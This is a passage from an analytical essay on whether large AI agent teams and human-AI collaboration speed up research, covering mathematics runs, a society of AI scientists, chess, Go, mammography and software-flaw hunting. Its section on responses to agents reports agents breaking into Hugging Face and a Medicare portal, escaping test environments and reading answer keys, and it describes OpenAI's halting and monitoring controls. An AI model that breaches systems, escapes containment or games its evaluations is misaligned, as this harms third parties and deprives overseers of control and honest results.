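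According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. With 10,000 agents, that comes to 13 million tokens each, or about 41 a second for the whole 88 hours. This is close to Erdil's estimate of 50 a second for an ordinary model, so the agents must have been writing almost without a break. A single agent would have needed a century to write as much at the same rate. Each agent sent only about three messages an hour, so it worked on its own most of the time.

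The team's work cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The team used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as Leech and colleagues estimate for a typical result in OpenAI's October release. A team that size is worth the cost only for a few very important problems.

The problem may have been too hard for a single agent, but one successful run isn't enough to tell how much of the result came from using 10,000 agents and how much from the model, or whether a thousand agents would have been enough. OpenAI used a new model that it describes as far more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it gave the model's sudden improvement as one reason for the attempt.

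Some of the credit may belong to people outside the company. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex. The proof is correct either way, but if part of the idea came from outside, it took longer than 88 hours to find. Axios notes that the dispute also leaves researchers unsure whether they can safely use tools from companies like OpenAI for unpublished work.

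### A society of 936 AI scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, tested a much looser kind of group. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) summarises the preprint in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

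The 936 agents exchanged around 9,500 messages in twelve weeks, or about ten each, while the average Navier–Stokes agent sent 270 in less than four days. The 936 agents therefore worked more like a scientific community than a team with one goal, and their results are better evidence of what such a community produces than of the best that close teamwork can do.

The agents were good at checking numbers. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own work before publishing it. Other agents recomputed main findings from the saved data and reproduced every claim they tested. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests the agents were willing to publish failures.

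The agents checked work much less reliably when they only read the text. One laboratory set up a journal whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, the referees caught the flaw in 11. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections openly mentioned the weakness. If half of all submissions had such a flaw, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that the paper was flawed from 50% to only 52%.

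Checking the code and data exposed serious problems. When the journal's AI editor read the programs behind three submissions, it found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes, including a program that looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. Later, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion of the study in question.

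The agents were worst at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Because many agents ran on the same few models, they overlooked the same things, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would have helped little.

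### Rigorous work with few new ideas

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than human research but with far fewer new concepts. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with two comparisons, each of which has a weakness.

In the first, two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, with authorship hidden.

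| Quality | Agents' average lead over humans, in points |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for repeating results. Work from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The ratings are also doubtful, because the Gemini models judged only the text. All 21 text-only AI judges tested in the same study failed a simple check that used text with the words scrambled.

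The second comparison, on *continual learning* (how a model can keep learning without losing what it already knows), showed a much larger difference in novelty. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a test or a way of posing the problem, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A fix that beat the best existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a setting the agents had built themselves.

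However, leading conferences, which select for novelty, had accepted all of the human papers, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. The difference would probably be smaller if the comparison included rejected human papers. It is still very large, and the agents had twelve weeks and access to all of one another's work. Chains of citations, in which one study builds on another, were not longer than chance would predict.

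### Naam's argument that more agents mainly buy speed

The futurist and science-fiction writer Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this pattern is general. He says that more agents solve many problems faster but do much less to make harder problems solvable, and by intelligence he means the ability to solve harder problems. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that extra AI researchers keep adding a fair amount of progress. Naam plots those assumptions next to curves from experiments with real agent teams. The experimental curves are already far below the assumed ones at 100 agents, and orders of magnitude below them when he extends both to a billion agents.

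He also reports that in ordinary research work at OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a fixed power of tokens, each doubling of tokens increased the number of experiments by about 7%.

That figure is weak evidence about agent teams. Agents also use tokens for reading, writing and debugging, and a laboratory can't run more experiments than its chips allow, however many agents design them. The count also doesn't measure whether the experiments got better. An agent that used its extra tokens to choose one good experiment instead of three poor ones would make the ratio look worse. So a shortage of chips explains the figure at least as well as a lack of ability in the agents does.

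In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. He also accepts that there have been too few experiments with agent teams, and he has made predictions about newly released Anthropic data to test his argument. The economist Noah Smith, who published both essays on his blog, doubts that the question matters much while the models keep improving so quickly.

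Results in mathematics give Smith some support. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt, not a huge team of agents. Better models could solve many problems that older models had not solved, no matter how many agents were run.

### Whether small teams predict large ones

Naam's step from 100 agents to a billion is the least certain part of his argument. Even with independent agents and a perfect checker, the benefit of adding agents can vary widely with the problem. If each agent has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time and at least one of 100 almost always, so adding more than that barely helps.

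Now suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of success. A team of 100 agents would succeed only 1% of the time, so a single trial would almost certainly show no benefit from the team, but a team of 10,000 would succeed 63% of the time. If performance levels off at 100 agents on one set of problems, we can therefore infer little about what 10,000 could do on harder ones.

Naam could still be right. In an experiment with 100 agents, a problem that each agent solves once in 10,000 tries usually looks the same as one that no agent could solve. If all the agents share a blind spot, running a billion of them won't remove it. The calculation also leaves out communication, which could make a large team better or worse than the same number of independent agents.

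Better coordination could also change the curve, as the coordinators did in the 1,000-hour job example. This bears on how fast the limit on useful parallel work will rise, which Trammell's model leaves open. Epoch AI expected developers to stop giving agents fixed roles and instead train models to decide how many helpers they need and how to divide the work.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, tried a version of this in which agents organise their own teams without a central planner. They argue that centrally planned systems struggle to explore several directions at once and keep track of which ones failed. Their agents worked on predicting how changes to a protein affect what it does. For the binding of the coronavirus's spike protein to human cells, the agents found a method whose predictions matched measurements 12.5% better than the previous best. The same method, unchanged,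 did 6.5% better across all 217 data sets in a standard collection, so the agents had not simply fitted it to one case. These gains don't by themselves show how much the form of organisation contributed, because a better model could also have produced them.

More sharing can make agents explore less. When Ahmad and colleagues let agents see one another's scores in controlled trials, the agents concentrated on whichever approach was ahead early on. FunSearch kept separate populations of programs to prevent this. In the example of the proof that needs two ideas, a team that concentrated on the first idea might never find the second.

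## Whether fast thinking and acting gives fast results

Language models write much faster than people, and large agent teams can do weeks of work in hours. How much sooner they finish a job also depends on how often they have to redo the work and how long they wait for machines, experiments and people.

### Words per second

The Navier–Stokes agents each averaged about 41 tokens a second, a normal speed on ordinary chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes a "fast mode" for Anthropic's Claude Opus that runs 2.5 times faster for six times the price. Specialized chips are faster still. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, each of which takes up most of a silicon wafer.

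The table converts these speeds to words, at 20 words for every 50 tokens as before, and sets them beside typical human speeds.

| Activity | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Fast typing | 1 |
| Talking | 2.5 |
| Reading | 4 |
| Model on ordinary chips (41 tokens) | 16 |
| The same model 2.5 times faster | 41 |
| Small model on special chips (1,000 tokens) | 400 |

A model on ordinary chips therefore writes about four times as fast as a person reads. But models that reason before they answer write a lot of text that nobody needs to read. If nine tenths of the output is this scratch work, the model delivers finished text at 1.6 words a second, which is slower than a person talks.

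Extra speed is worth most when somebody is waiting. When Opus 4.7 came out without a fast mode, many engineers at SemiAnalysis were willing to accept slightly worse work for more speed, because speed kept them in a "flow state". Suppose a task takes a model ten minutes and costs $2, while fast mode finishes it in four minutes for $12. The customer pays $10 more to save six minutes, which is worthwhile if the person waiting earns more than $100 an hour, but not if the agent is working overnight.

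### The same tasks, timed

Few studies time people and agents on the same whole tasks, but the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes one that used a set of robot tasks. People working with an AI model were about twice as effective as people without one, and took 181 minutes to complete the set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of the tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, about 19 times faster. This comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because people had also struggled with the task it failed, moving a ball back to its starting position, and that task probably accounts for some of their 181 minutes.

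A robot moves no faster when a model controls it. If the robot could do nearly everything in under ten minutes, people must have spent most of their three hours working out what to tell it. The model saved so much time because it did this thinking faster.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not how long it takes an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says this person is assumed to have little or no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. An agent might finish a "two-hour task" in ten minutes, and so might a person who knows the project well.

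### Translating half a million lines of code

Translating a program from one programming language to another involves little waiting. The old version also provides a good check on the new one, which should produce the same output from the same input. The Bun translation that Genewein and colleagues cite, 500,000 lines in under two weeks, was from Zig to Rust.

At ten tokens a line, the new version would be about 5 million tokens. A single agent writing 50 tokens a second could produce that in 28 hours, about a twelfth of the two weeks. The rest of the time must have gone on other things, such as reading the old code, running tests, fixing mistakes and waiting for people to make decisions. A fast typist would need about 14 working weeks just to type the same text. No human team did the same job for comparison, but it's hard to see how a few programmers could have finished it in two weeks without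 AI.

### The flash crash of 2010

Long before language models existed, machines were acting too fast for people to step in. On 6 May 2010, when share prices were already falling, an American fund company started an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in a joint report that September.

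The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, though the fund had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. Other firms' computers, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

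The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, but it regained most of the sudden fall within about 20 minutes. The turning point came when an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused futures trading for only five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. Nobody could have understood the situation and decided to stop trading as quickly as the safeguard did.

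### How quickly people responded to agents in 2026

After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. There is no similar remedy when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers and copies data, so a slow response is more harmful.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives dates for the company's response but not the time the agents took. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covers OpenAI's August announcement.

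| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and shut down the service that ran its training environments |
| Late July and early August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Restricted an unreleased model, Astra, which might have dangerous hacking abilities and had not taken part in the break-in |
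| 18 August | Announced the pause and new security measures |

The other well-known case took much longer to come out. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. So at least two months passed before the government could begin its own response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from test environments.

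OpenAI can now stop an agent much faster than it can investigate one. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers all the company's research that runs models, and it also stops their output if it fails.

An agent writing 41 tokens a second produces about 1,400 tokens in 35 seconds, so a team of 10,000 would produce 14 million. The thousand fast copies from the earlier example would do nearly 500 person-hours of work in that time. Real agents are much slower than those copies, so 35 seconds is a short time for them. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to intervene. If a problem goes unnoticed for an hour, the agent has about a hundred times as long to act as it does during the halt. Halting the agent also doesn't undo what it has already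 done.

Automatic rules can remove some of that delay, as they did in 2010. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Such a rule works for a clear signal like a forbidden connection, but it is harder to write one for an agent that misuses access it is supposed to have.

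### Drug trials, chip factories and training runs

AI has mostly shortened the part of drug development before human trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that acts on that target. It had a candidate drug, rentosertib, after about 18 months, compared with a more usual four years. Human trials began in late 2021, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial with 71 patients in June 2025. Those patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and AI could not shorten that period.

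Suppose discovery normally takes four years, and testing and approval take eight. Cutting discovery to 18 months shortens the whole process from 12 years to nine and a half. By Amdahl's law, even instant discovery would leave eight years.

Better choices of which drugs to test could help in a different way, because most drugs that enter trials fail. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. If a company could double its overall success rate, it would need half as many trials for each successful drug, but each successful drug would take as long to test as before.

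Chip factories involve even more waiting. TSMC, the largest maker of chips for other companies, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. Even in a running factory, an advanced chip takes about three months to make, because each wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, one after another. AI has improved the design of some chip circuits, but people still have to build the factory and install and adjust the machines.

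A large training run can last for months, and each update to a model's weights depends on the one before. Agents have shortened the work around the run. According to OpenAI, they are good at solving problems with research infrastructure. Several teams there used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

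Better methods can shorten a training run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year. A 90-day run could take 30 days a year later on the same chips. But developers have generally preferred better models to shorter runs, and the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year.

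Safety measures also add some waiting. Fortune reports that OpenAI expected its new controls to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. But restrictions on one model don't necessarily slow a company's research as a whole. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

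### Better experiments and less waiting

An AI system that can't make experiments run faster may still be able to run fewer of them. The eight research tasks in *TasteVal*, such as choosing training data for a language model, test this ability. A separate coding agent writes and runs the experiments the system being tested describes. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall.

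At 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, Claude Opus 5.5 would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 40 hours. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

More thinking can reduce the number of experiments a model needs. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, until the experiment finished or it had written at least 200,000 tokens. It often used the time to predict the result in numbers and to decide what would make it stop the experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38% (95% confidence interval from 14% worse to 118% better), and its total cost rose by 53%. The efficiency gain could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if thinking can replace some of the waiting.

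A researcher who could predict every result would not need to run experiments. *TasteVal* also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. It compared the models with a simple baseline, which guesses that the next score will equal the last, and with a perfect forecaster, which would still make some errors because scores vary randomly between runs. The best models had closed about half the gap between the baseline and the perfect forecaster. If the current trend continued, models would close 90% of it by October 2030.

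The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, people measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through. People usually changed one thing at a time.

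Much of the models' efficiency also depends on having a clear goal. *TasteVal* tested models on four of the tasks without a way to score their work, so they had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be partly due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could still score their work. But many real research problems have no ready-made score. The tasks also used one chip and took under ten minutes to score, unlike a large training run.

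None of the 540 solutions that *TasteVal* classified contained a truly new component. Neither did any of the experts' solutions, which suggests that the tasks didn't require one. Choosing the question may matter more, because even a well-designed experiment wastes the time spent waiting for it if the question is unimportant. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

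### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's own figures come from everyday research, where the goals are less clearly defined. Its November report, as summarised by EconoTimes, estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give agents, rather than from better agents. Success varies greatly with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running finished models.

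Failures limit how much time a fast agent can save. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, an agent attempts it in 30 minutes, and checking the result takes the person 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person does the whole task after a failure, the average time is

30 + 20 + 0.54 × 180 = 147 minutes

which is only about 1.2 times as fast as the person alone. An agent that finished instantly would reduce this to 117 minutes. Raising the success rate to 90% with the slower agent would reduce it to 68. At these success rates, reliability is worth more than speed. The example is a little pessimistic, because a failed attempt may still leave something useful, and a person can do other work while the agent runs.

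Running several agents at once is another way to get more done. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 such days per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times as much agent running time produced 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had many more chips than in 2025.

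OpenAI's researchers seem to regard computing power as scarcer than staff. When the company asked what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. This fits OpenAI's expectation that computing power may become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI research as a whole has become faster. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, Anthropic had removed much of the most informative evidence from the published version, and the gains may not extend to research with vaguer goals. *Can AI automate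 AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on a separate test that AI cannot yet automate the work. Still, if METR is right, AI has already nearly doubled the pace of one kind of progress at a company where people still make many of the decisions.

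## Whether people using AI keep pace with AI working alone

Barak and Edelman, like Drexler, expect people to remain competitive because they will have AI too. In a contest, that requires a person with an AI system to do at least as well as the system would alone. Chess is the contest in which people have teamed up with AI the longest.

### Human and computer teams in chess

In *freestyle chess*, players may use any help they like, including several chess programs at once. Players call a human working with programs a *centaur*. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008. According to Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, centaurs did better overall than programs playing alone, despite some spectacular results for the programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that in one tournament, three grandmasters with computers and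 human helpers knocked out nearly all opponents that relied mainly on a computer, though a team called ZackS won.

The moves themselves are less clear evidence. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from those tournaments and 849 by programs playing alone in the same period. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half of the top places for keeping their mistakes small. The programs that did best on that second measure had more thinking time than most freestyle games allowed, so the comparison was a little unfair to the freestyle entrants.

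The most direct test is a 2014 tournament that Nickel directed. After 18 of its 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against programs.

| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. If both sides had played White equally often, the centaurs would have scored about 54%, a lead of roughly 30 Elo points. Only 37 games had a winner, so luck could account for much of that lead. The "programs alone" also had some human help, because their owners prepared their opening moves. One private program on very powerful hardware tied with the centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

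According to Nickel, the humans chose which program to follow when results differed, decided which lines to examine more deeply, and picked openings that exposed an opposing program's known weaknesses. They also lost time operating the software and made mistakes. One player missed a winning attack because his programs rated the position as a draw. His opponent's program found the winning move while the player was still thinking.

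There is little later evidence. Ozymandias (2019), in a history posted on a centaur chess forum, lists only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the previous decade. Play continued in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning its world championship with two more wins than losses, compared with twelve more for an earlier champion. One of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards says the latest programs have removed most of what a hard-working human could add, and that strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win.

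All those draws don't prove that people add nothing, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw and very strong programs leave little for anybody to improve. But software now does even the human partner's old job of choosing between programs, as Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) points out. So the human contribution was real in 2005, small at best by 2014 and probably close to zero by the early 2020s, though nobody ran the tournaments that would show when it disappeared.

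### How much Go players learned from programs

People can also study with an AI system and then work without it. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If KataGo's choice gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

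The quality of human play in Go hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available the following year. Most moves improved by about 0.6 points. The first move that made a game differ from every earlier game on record improved by 1.1 points.

These gains accumulate over a game. Shin and colleagues studied the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player. Over 30 moves, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 percentage points, which would raise a player's chance of winning an even game from 50% to 68% against an opponent who has not improved. The real benefit would be smaller, because KataGo's estimates are based on much better play in the rest of the game than humans manage.

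The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also improved, as did moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games no longer followed any known sequence. Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of players without access to programs, but the timing makes another cause unlikely.

After six years of learning from Go programs, people were still far behind them. Based on 2022 ratings, the best player in the world would have won only about 3% of games against KataGo running 512 simulations per move.

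### What 106 experiments found

Outside games, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 *effect sizes*, which express differences in performance in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared. A positive effect size means that the combination did better.

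| Comparison | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger one alone. The 95% confidence interval for the overall loss runs from −0.39 to −0.07. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 effect sizes came from them. But the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant.

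The last row matters most for whether people can keep up with AI, because it covers the cases where AI alone does better than people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments. When spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task seem to have known when to overrule the AI.

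A little arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose an AI system is right with probability *a*, and a person has the final say. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *r* of its right ones. The person improves on the AI only if

*c*/*r* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

When an AI is 73% accurate, a person overruling some of its answers has to be about 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one to match the AI working alone. The required ratio rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99%.

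In more than 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance, and these showed a gain on average but provided far too little data to rely on. Most of the AI systems were also simple classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

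### The same question with newer models

Newer evidence still shows a loss from combining people with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents repeat the review for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although these experiments may have differed in other ways too. The review accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

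In a 2024 experiment cited by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, using GPT-4, now an older model, barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Their median score was 74% without it and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to find the most that people could add to an AI model's accuracy. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, recruited online, answered questions that tested knowledge, reading of long texts and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was raised accuracy to 69.3%. Even a perfect rule for choosing would have reached only about 78%, because the model was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of questions. The model was also about as confident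 when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to show when to choose the people's answer.

Some recent results favour the combination:

- In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order after seeing a language model's advice did about 10% better than the better of people and the model. Both sides also had a standard ordering formula.
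- *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve.
- The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models beat groups of either kind, because they made different mistakes.

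By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining human and AI forecasts of how well new ventures would do. The best human expert's forecasts added nothing to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment only averaged finished forecasts, so people and models might have done better if they had discussed the ventures with each other.

### Reading mammograms

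Breast cancer screening is one of the best-tested cases in which people and AI do well together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, AI assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

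Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms were equally rare in both groups, and radiologists had less work with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

The trial did not test AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, offers some evidence. Two radiologists and an AI system read the scans of 55,581 women. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported the results.

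| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The last figure is the total because the study counted only cancers that at least one reader had flagged. Adding a radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 scans. At a minute per scan, that is about 60 hours of a radiologist's time for each extra cancer, which many health services would consider worthwhile. AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with 768 false alarms per 100,000 women instead of 1,382. The scans date from 2021 and 2022, so a current system might leave fewer cancers for the radiologist to find.

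A Spanish study let AI clear low-risk scans without a human reader, so radiologists spent their time on the third of scans where they were most likely to be useful. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut radiologists' work by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The share of women called back for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

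### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

In software security, AI has greatly sped up the first step, finding flaws, but people still have to finish the job. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs and lists what it finds in a public ledger.

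VulnCheck, a security company, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger in early November, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Nearly 12,000 were new since September, but the number marked as fixed had grown by only 15, to 217. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the findings they had received. Most findings had not reached them because Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates by October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

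The ledger makes repair look slower than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it covers only open-source software, so flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products don't appear. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the ledger's confirmed fixes had risen to 629 out of 5,087 by 30 November. Some of that increase may come from better record-keeping.

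Some reports also don't need a fix. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to read 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service to decide that 19 of them did not describe vulnerabilities. Mozilla has paid staff for this work, but many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers.

### Whether speed favours attackers or defenders

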